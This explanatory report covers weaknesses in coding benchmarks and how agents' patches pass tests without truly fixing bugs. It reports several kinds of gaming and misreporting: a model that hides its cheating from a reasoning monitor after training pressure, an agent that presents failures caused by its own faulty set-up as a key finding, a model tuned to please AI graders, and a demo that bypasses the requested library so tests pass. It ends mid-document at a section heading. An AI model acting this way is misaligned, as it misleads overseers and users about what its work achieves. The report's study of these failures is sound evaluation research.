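Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and they often mention shortcuts openly in it. Developers can use this reasoning to detect reward hacking without depending on the tests, but they will miss some cases. In evaluations designed to reveal grader-following, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts from the two o3 checkpoints, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

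Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, while a second model checked its reasoning for signs of this. When they added a penalty for reasoning that the second model flagged, openly stated plans to cheat largely disappeared. Anyone counting only those plans would have seen a great improvement, but under strong training pressure the model still often cheated and no longer wrote down that it meant to.

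A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training rewards both. This is Goodhart's law applied to the method of detecting shortcuts. Before the penalty, the written reasoning was informative partly because the model gained nothing by leaving things out. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on it. Hidden tests can lose their value in the same way if a developer repeatedly keeps whichever version scores best on them, because the developer is then selecting for scores on those particular tests. Only with new tests can the developer measure how much of the improvement is real.

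## SWE-bench: accepted patches that do not fix the bug

AI companies have often cited the benchmark SWE-bench as a measure of how well their models program. Its tasks are real bug reports and requests for changes from open-source projects, and a patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's own tests. Several groups have written new tests for these tasks, which reject many patches that the original tests accepted.

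### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) collects 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task pairs an *issue*, a bug report or request for a change, with the *pull request* that resolved it. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. Claude 2, the best model tested in the paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

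The agent receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, and a script applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken anything else.

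The patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both groups, and both groups depend on the human change. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes how the benchmark's builders kept only merged pull requests that changed the tests, then ran the tests to confirm that they failed before the fix and passed after it.

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. Experienced programmers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewing each task, and removed those that seemed unfair or unclear. The subset is fairly easy by today's standards. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. It also reports that nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django. SWE-Bench Pro is a later,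 harder benchmark of the same kind. Its 731 public tasks cover Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, and the human fixes average 107 lines.

### Why a test for one fix may accept others

Suppose a calendar project treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and its tests cover only 2023 and 2024. A user reports that the code wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. A developer adds the full century rule and a test for 1900, which fails on the old code and passes on the new. In a benchmark, the 1900 test becomes the fail-to-pass test, and the tests for 2023 and 2024 become the pass-to-pass tests.

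An agent then submits a patch that treats every century year as an ordinary year. The patch passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 2000, which even the old code got right. The developer had no reason to test 2000 because her own fix handled it. Her test only had to fail on the old code and pass on her fix, but in a benchmark it is used to check other patches, which can contain different mistakes.

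Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how often tests that fail before a bug fix and pass after it also judge other patches correctly. They asked coding agents to write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on the human fix and on 82,579 other patches. The best agent by their main measure, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it on 59% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9% of the tasks. That standard is strict, since there were about 130 patches per task, but even on average the tests accepted only 50% of correct patches, while rejecting 89% of incorrect ones.

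One of these tests was for Caddy, a web server that failed to start if one setting listed several network addresses. The test failed on the old code and passed with the human fix. However, it accepted an incorrect patch because it ignored the order of the addresses, and rejected a correct one because it required an error when the setting was empty. The issue mentions neither the order nor the error. Lu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, so the order those tests require may be as arbitrary as the error.

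### Running the rest of the developers' tests

The official script runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, so a patch can break a feature tested in another file and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 accepted SWE-bench Verified patches written by three agents. They ignored tests that gave inconsistent results with the human fix, and failures that concerned only coding style.

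Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed tests that the human fix passed. Counting these as failures lowered the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One patch changed how Django encodes session data, and a test in another file showed that the existing decoding function no longer worked with the new encoding.

Wang, Pradel and Liu used differential testing to find mistakes that the full suites also missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, prompts a language model to write tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

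The researchers then inspected 77 of the 260 patches to see which were actually wrong, reading the issue, the code and the test results. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. One undecided patch concerned saving figures from Matplotlib, a plotting library. After reloading, a figure has no drawing canvas with the agent's patch but still has one with the human fix, and the issue doesn't say which behaviour the users wanted. For such patches the requirements are missing, and more tests can't supply them. (METR, a research organisation, has since asked maintainers to judge passing patches directly.)

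Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from this sample that 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, counting all the undecided patches as right. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches that both the full suites and PatchDiff missed.

Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test the developers had written. An example from SymPy, an algebra library, resembles the repairs by deletion that GenProg found. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) in SymPy failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever automatic evaluation was off, which allowed the point (1, 2) but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

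### Extra tests and a faulty grading script

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted to create tests that anyone could add to the benchmark permanently. They had GPT-4o write new tests for each task and used the human fix as the oracle. Whenever an accepted patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers examined the case to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate.

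One task required Seaborn, a plotting library, to fit a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, the x and y values were missing from the same rows. An accepted patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. This works when x and y are missing from the same rows, but the patch failed a new test in which only an x value was missing.

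The researchers also found errors in the grading script, which reads test names and results from a log. It misread entries that spanned multiple lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. More than half of the tasks had such mistakes in their test lists.

On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrongly accepted patches and a corrected script exposed 79. Two patches appear in both counts, so the total was 169. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, the total was 176. After these corrections, the two leading agents on Verified, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, were tied at 53.6%.

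These totals are small compared with the number of accepted patches. The new tests exposed inadequate suites for only 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. The other suites may have been sound, or GPT-4o may not have generated the inputs needed to expose their flaws. A more aggressive search showed which explanation was correct.

### Attacking the tests with plausible wrong patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a stronger model, GPT-5, and a procedure that looks for weaknesses in the tests:

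1. The model reads the issue, the human fix and the original tests, and writes additional tests. It then rewrites any that seem to depend on the details of the human fix.
2. A program finds the code that affects the changed lines or depends on them, and the model writes tests for any such code that the tests don't execute.
3. The model writes mutants of the human fix that look plausible and pass the original tests. Three model judgements decide by majority whether each mutant really behaves differently from the human fix.
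4. If a wrong mutant passes the strengthened suite, the model writes a test to kill it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model relaxes the test responsible.

One mutant came from a task in Astropy, an astronomy library. The task was to make a file reader ignore capitalization. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The original tests used only the first two spellings, so the mutant passed.

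The first set of additional tests exposed a wrongly accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Testing the unexecuted code raised the number only to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. Most of that increase came from checking behaviour more closely in code that the tests already ran.

A Django task shows why running the code isn't enough. The issue asked Django to pass the password in an environment variable (a named setting that one program hands to another) when it starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. Python requires such variables to be text. The human fix contains the line `env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`, where `str` converts any value to text. In 25 accepted patches, the line was effectively `env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd`, without the conversion.

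The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so `str` has no effect and the two versions behave identically. If the password is the number 12345, the human version converts it to the text "12345", but the other version passes a number, and Python stops with an error. The original test ran the faulty line, so its coverage did not reveal the problem. All 25 patches, including one from the agent at the top of the leaderboard, failed a test with a password that isn't text.

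SWE-ABS counts these patches as wrong, but a cautious reviewer might not. The request, as the researchers summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so only the human fix reveals this requirement. Other rejections are clearer. Another Django issue concerned the "Save as new" button, which should appear for users who have permission to add records because it creates a new one. One agent's patch also required permission to change existing records, and none of the original tests included a user who could add records but not change them. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

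The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.78%. The table shows the effect on the five highest-ranked agents.

| Agent | Original score | Score with strengthened tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Sonar Foundation Agent + Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8th to 2nd |
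| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
| Warp | 75.8% | 62.4% | 6th to 4th |
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |

The drop in scores matters more than the new ranking. TRAE, the original leader, lost 16.6 points but is only 3.2 points (16 tasks) behind the new leader, and rankings based on such small gaps were never very informative. All of these agents date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

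Strengthening a suite can also make it unfair. The researchers found that 53 of the 500 new suites required details of the human fix that the issue did not. For instance, one task was to fix a crash in pytest, a testing tool. The human fix happened to limit some displayed text to 42 characters, and one of the new tests required that limit. The researchers corrected these suites before calculating the 19.78%. Excluding every rejection on those 53 tasks instead would leave 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

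The tests from UTBoost rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, less than 1%. The original verdicts were also the same, so the twentyfold difference came from the tests. A second checker can therefore detect few false acceptances simply because it is weak too.

SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on Verified, which suggests that the tests for Pro's harder tasks were at least as weak. It exposed wrongly accepted patches on 97 of the 150 tasks (65%), compared with 50% on Verified. Those percentages overstate the difference, because the Pro sample included only tasks with at least one accepted patch, while the 500 Verified tasks include some that no agent had solved.

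### OpenAI withdraws two recommendations

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

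Auditors found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). At least 16% of the whole benchmark is therefore flawed, even if the other 362 tasks have no flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details and rejected working solutions. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not request, and another 5.1% had other faults.

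In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. A SymPy task came from a pull request that resolved three issues, but models received the description of only one. They often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

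Some models nevertheless passed tests like these. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or specific details of the description for some tasks, presumably because the tasks had been in the training data. Tests for unstated details therefore tend to favor models whose training data included the answer.

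OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, it audited SWE-Bench Pro too, after scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A researcher then judged each flagged task after AI agents had investigated it, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

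It sorted the faults into four categories:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* don't check the requested feature thoroughly, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

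The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Low coverage was the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agents' review. OpenAI thinks the agents' review undercounted some faults. One possible reason is that the engineers had to judge each task from its description, tests and human fix before they could use the pipeline's analysis.

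The 80.3% score is hard to interpret if 30% of the tasks are broken. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks that make up about 10% of the benchmark. It may have guessed or remembered unstated details, or weak tests may have accepted incomplete fixes. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings from both audits but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the scores on the sound tasks alone.

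### Why audits find strict tests more easily than weak ones

The studies that strengthened the tests concern incorrect patches that pass. OpenAI's audits mostly concern the opposite error, correct patches that fail. This is largely because the groups examined different results. Developers tend to audit the tasks that their models fail, since a pass usually doesn't prompt an investigation.

Auditing only the tasks a model fails, or only those it passes, can greatly distort how common each kind of test fault appears. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 80 have tests that are too strict, 80 have tests that are too weak, and 340 are sound. A model passes 10% of the strict tasks, 90% of the weak ones and 75% of the sound ones. It then fails 165 tasks, of which 72 are strict, 8 are weak and 85 are sound. An auditor who examines only these failures finds nine times as many strict tasks as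 weak ones, although the two faults are equally common. The ratio is reversed among the 335 passes, which include 72 weak tasks and 8 strict ones.

The February audit examined 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. Tasks with weak tests are easy to pass, so o3 would usually have solved them and the audit would have left them out. The lack of a category for weak tests in the audit is therefore not evidence that they were rare. Brand and Denain similarly selected difficult tasks in 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, found 14 invalid, and estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. That estimate covers unclear descriptions and excessively strict tests. They acknowledged separately that passing patches might contain new bugs.

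OpenAI's July audit was broader. Its filter covered the models' attempts and the tests as well as the failure records, and it did find weak tests. But the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter flagged. If the filter missed weak tests as often as the agents' review did, the other 445 tasks contain more of them, so 9.4% is better treated as a minimum.

However, selection by failure can't explain everything. The reviewers who produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 assessed the tasks themselves rather than a model's failures. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists overly specific tests, vague descriptions and unreliable set-ups as the three problems, and says that the tests and set-ups caused correct solutions to be rejected. The reviewers also assessed the quality of the tests, but still approved the suites that SWE-ABS later found inadequate on half of the tasks.

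Weak tests are also harder to spot than overly strict ones. An overly strict test contains a requirement that the description doesn't justify, so a reviewer can find it by comparing the two. A reviewer can spot a weak test only by imagining a wrong patch that would pass it. For example, the test that uses the password "secret" looks fine until someone thinks of a password that is a number.

The studies of accepted patches have the opposite limitation. Wang, Pradel and Liu, UTBoost and SWE-ABS all started from patches that had passed, so they could not measure how many good patches the original tests had rejected. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections move a score in opposite directions, so it could be close to the true success rate even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Adjusting the score for only one kind of error may therefore make it less accurate.

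*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-Bench Pro, so the sample did not depend on which tasks models had failed. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient, as one would expect if the other audits had undercounted weak tests. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supplied an email address, so a patch that still required one could pass. The audit drew on assessments by Claude, so its individual verdicts deserve less confidence than those of five engineers.

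## Passing patches judged by maintainers, review rules and security tests

A project can reject a patch that fixes the reported bug. An agent could repair the leap-year function by replacing the calculation with a hard-coded list of every leap year from 1600 to 2400. If the calendar handles only those years, the patch gives the right answer for every date and passes any test of its output, but a maintainer would probably ask for the short rule instead. SWE-bench's tests don't measure whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or resists attack.

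### Maintainers review passing patches

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether open-source maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. They worked on GitHub as usual, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being acceptable, from 0 to 100%.

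These reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. The projects' automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. This second difference favoured the agents, since real contributors usually have to supply tests.

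### Adjusting for disagreement among maintainers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, but the final decision depends partly on the reviewer's taste, so even a good patch may be rejected.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. The automated grader accepts every human patch, so its scores need no adjustment.

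On average, the models' adjusted scores from the maintainers were 24.2 percentage points below their scores from the grader. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If G is the grader's pass rate and M the maintainers' acceptance rate, then

G − M = 34.9 and G − M/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M·(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so the maintainers accepted about 23% of patches (M) and about 58% passed the tests (G). Dividing M by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 33%. The maintainers turned down about 60% of the passing patches, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR itself reports that roughly half would not be merged.

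The adjustment assumes that maintainers treat good patches alike, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Let s be the share of a model's patches that deserve to be merged, and h the probability that a maintainer accepts a patch that doesn't. The adjusted score is then

s + (1 − s)·h/0.68,

which equals s only if h is zero. If maintainers sometimes let bad patches through, the adjusted score is too high and the real gap is wider than 24 points. On the other hand, a maintainer may have recognised some human patches because they were already in the project. That would raise the 68% and make the models look worse than they are.

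The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

METR also counted patches that failed the tests as unacceptable, which understates the models' performance wherever the tests are too strict. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and the maintainers found valid patches for only one issue. Correcting for this changed the results little, though METR had not chosen those patches at random.

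### Why the maintainers rejected them

Some rejections were for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards, which functional tests can't be expected to catch. Others were for patches that broke other code or failed at their core function, either because they didn't resolve the issue or because they had bugs. These are ordinary false acceptances, which the tests were supposed to prevent.

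The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but more of its patches passed the tests and failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had few additional patches accepted, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

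METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as acceptable if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Most of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of what the grader gave them, so maintainers' strictness over the final decision doesn't fully explain the gap.

METR also estimated each model's "time horizon", the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference robust.

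It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the grader's, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), so chance could plausibly explain the difference. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the grader's.

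Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

### Turning review comments into tests

Maintainers have to review every new model's patches from scratch, but a test can be rerun with almost no effort. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore turned some of reviewers' requests into tests.

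Their introductory example comes from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor changed a public data format so that users could leave certain extra fields out of the library's output. A reviewer objected that this would break other people's code and suggested adding a parameter instead. The contributor's first design would pass a test checking that the fields are left out, but fail one checking that code written for the old format still works.

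To build the benchmark, He and colleagues used a language model to extract specific requests from review comments. They discarded requests about formatting, naming or documentation, along with any too vague to test. An agent then looked for a place in another project where the same rule would make sense, and introduced a bug there. It wrote a functional test for the bug, a constraint test for the rule, and two repairs. One repair had to pass the functional test but fail the constraint test, to confirm that fixing the bug doesn't automatically satisfy the rule. The other had to pass both tests, to confirm that an agent can fix the bug and follow the rule at once. The researchers inspected every task that passed the automatic checks and kept 303, in 75 Python projects.

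In one task, the code that exports a table for Stata, a statistics program, silently accepts a type of number that the code doesn't support. The functional test requires an error instead, and the constraint test requires the error message to name the unsupported type. An agent that raises an error with no explanation passes the functional test but fails the constraint test.

He and colleagues ran four models on every task twice, once with the rule in the instructions and once without it. The tests were the same both times, and the agents never saw them. The table shows how many patches passed the functional tests and how many of those broke the rule.

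| Model | Passed, rule given | Of these, broke the rule | Passed, rule withheld | Of these, broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (29.5%) | 229 | 104 (45.4%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (35.8%) | 217 | 107 (49.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (35.6%) | 212 | 97 (45.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 48 | 38 (79.2%) |
| Total | 644 | 221 (34.3%) | 706 | 346 (49.0%) |

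Even when the agents were given the rule, 34.3% of their working patches broke it. That figure doesn't estimate how often working patches break review rules in everyday programming, because He and colleagues built each task around a natural repair that breaks the rule and rejected any place in the code where every plausible fix would have satisfied it. They also left out everything reviewers care about that a program can't check. For both reasons, the 34.3% can't be compared with METR's "roughly half".

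The agents had the most trouble with rules that required a fix to apply more widely than the reported failure. Of GPT-5.5's working patches, 63% satisfied such rules, while 82% satisfied rules about distinguishing a missing value from an empty one. A patch written only for the example in the bug report will tend to break rules that require a wider fix.

### What changes when a rule becomes a test

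Adding a constraint test can change the verdict on a patch without changing its code. When the agent was not told the rule, the new tests rejected 346 patches that the functional tests had accepted. Some of those rejections seem harsh, because the agent could not have known, for example, that an error message had to name a type. This is a requirement gap, and a test for an unstated rule can be as unfair as the overly strict tests in SWE-bench. Once the instructions include the rule, a patch that breaks it fails to do what was asked, and a functional suite that accepts the patch has an evaluation gap.

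With the rule stated, the number of patches that passed both kinds of test rose from 360 to 423, but the number that passed the functional tests fell from 706 to 644. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement makes a repair more complicated and may steer an agent away from a simpler fix that works. The drop in functional passes was close to zero for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.4-mini passed the functional tests on 30 fewer tasks. Each model made only one attempt per task under each condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

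The effect would probably be different if developers trained agents on the constraint tests or used the tests to choose between patches. An agent could satisfy the Stata test with an error message that contained the type's name but was otherwise useless. There would also be no pressure to improve the naming and formatting that He and colleagues had to leave out, although reviewers care about those too.

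### Programs that work but are easy to attack

Functional tests can also miss security flaws, which are more serious. Suppose a web service lets users download their own files by name. A functional test requests `report.pdf` and checks that the right file arrives, so it passes whether or not the service checks where the path leads. Without that check, an attacker can request `../alice/report.pdf`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder", and receive Alice's file.

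Security tests alone aren't sufficient either, because a service can pass them by refusing every request. Attempts to make code secure can also remove logic that the task requires (*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, 2026). *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark for both security and functionality, therefore derives both kinds of tests from the same specification. It reports how many programs pass all the functional tests, how many pass all the security tests, and how many pass both.

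BaxBench does something similar for web servers. It has 28 applications, each to be written in 14 combinations of programming language and framework, which makes 392 tasks. After the functional tests, it attacks the running program with exploits that cover 13 types of weakness. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gives the benchmark's published results for three prompts with different amounts of security advice. The last column is calculated from the other two.

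| Security advice in the prompt | Works | Works and resists the exploits | Working programs that an exploit broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 56.1% | 118 of 338 (35%) |
| "Follow security best practices" | 84.7% | 66.1% | 73 of 332 (22%) |
| The specific weaknesses to avoid | 80.9% | 68.6% | 48 of 317 (15%) |

When the prompt gave no advice, more than a third of the working programs were vulnerable to at least one of the attacks. That prompt also produced the fewest programs that were both working and secure, yet a developer who compared the prompts by functional tests alone would choose it.

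As in SWE-Gate, stating the extra requirement helped overall but had a downside. Between the first prompt and the third, the number of programs that passed everything rose by 49, but the number that worked fell by 21. The third prompt is also rather unrealistic, because its writer has to know in advance which weaknesses a program is likely to have. "Secure" here means only that these particular exploits failed.

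### Grading ordinary work by hand

All of these tests are limited to properties that somebody thought of and found a way to check automatically. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes instead giving AI tasks that people regularly do at work and having people judge the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tried this with its own work.

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the set-up in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model received roughly the same information as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and attempted each task once without human help. Graders used a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to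 the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier rubric items and missed the harder ones.

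GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A script that checked whether the experiment had run and the report had a findings section would have passed this work, but a person who understood the experiment could see that the set-up had caused the failures.

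The next round, in November, covered newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and in October the models had done better on clearly defined work than on work requiring judgement. A model could therefore lead the index and still fall short of Epoch's standard. GPT-6.2 Astra, which matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, could fall short for another reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a newsletter writer's impression, so it is weak evidence.

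### The price of human judgement

Hand grading is slow and expensive, so studies that use it tend to be small. METR had to pay maintainers by the hour and could cover only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. Hong and colleagues say their tasks take more work to grade than those in most standard benchmarks.

Using several reviewers reduces the noise, but not by much. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 32% chance of rejecting a good patch, which is how often METR's maintainers turned down human ones. The chance that at least two out of three reject it is

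3 × 0.32² × 0.68 + 0.32³ ≈ 0.24.

Tripling the number of reviewers lowers the false-rejection rate only from 32% to 24%. If the reviewers share tastes, their errors are correlated and the improvement is even smaller.

Human standards also differ between organisations. Epoch's graders disliked a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 because it was too cluttered to communicate well, whereas their own designer had made a simple one. Another organisation might have accepted the cluttered chart. A rubric makes grading more consistent, but like any written list of requirements, it can leave things out.

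Having a model do the grading would save money, but according to the research organisation RAND, AI judges that apply rubrics are biased and often disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields and where safety is at stake.

However, people can eventually stop grading a given task by hand. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this kind of chart-making in its daily work.

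## A component library rebuilt under 222 hidden tests

In the coding benchmarks described so far, the tests at least ran the code the user had asked for. In a Microsoft experiment from June 2026, the tests often ran other code, while the requested code was unused or did not exist.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, the set of interface components that Microsoft uses in Office 365 and Teams. The table lets people sort and select rows, resize columns and navigate with the arrow keys. Microsoft wrote it for React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to rewrite it for Angular, another framework. The instructions called for a *library*, a package of components that other programmers can use in their own applications, and explicitly ruled out "monolithic demos".

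The React version, about 5,800 lines of code, served as the specification, which left little doubt about the intended behaviour. It passes all 222 tests, which opened pages in a real browser, clicked and dragged elements, and checked the results.

The agents were two configurations of GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total:

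- *No tests.* The prompt told the agent to check its own work against the React version. The researchers ran the tests afterwards.
- *Tests with a caution.* The agent could run the tests whenever it liked, but the prompt told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- *Tests without the caution.* The prompt told the agent to fix any failures and run the tests again, and to stop once they passed and it had covered what the task required.

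The agents could see the tests' names and results but not their source. Some names revealed the expected answer, such as a cell height of 34 pixels, but not which part of the program should produce it.

### Why the tests needed a demo

According to Angular's documentation, an Angular library cannot run on its own, so an application has to import it. A browser test therefore needs a demo application that puts the table on a page. Developers often build such demos with Storybook, a tool that displays components in isolation, in variations called "stories". The agents wrote these demos themselves. The tests looked up each story by its identifier and accepted any demo with the right identifiers.

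In one GPT-5.5 run, the column-resizing tests passed without running the library's method for setting column widths. When a user drags the edge of a column by 20 pixels, some code has to add 20 to the current width, enforce a minimum and remember the result. In the requested design, that code belongs to the library, and the demo only displays the table. In this run, the demo never called the library's method and used its own short function to do the same calculation. The tests passed because dragging the edge in the demo produced the right width. A programmer who used the library would get the untested method.

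### Checking whether the demo uses the library

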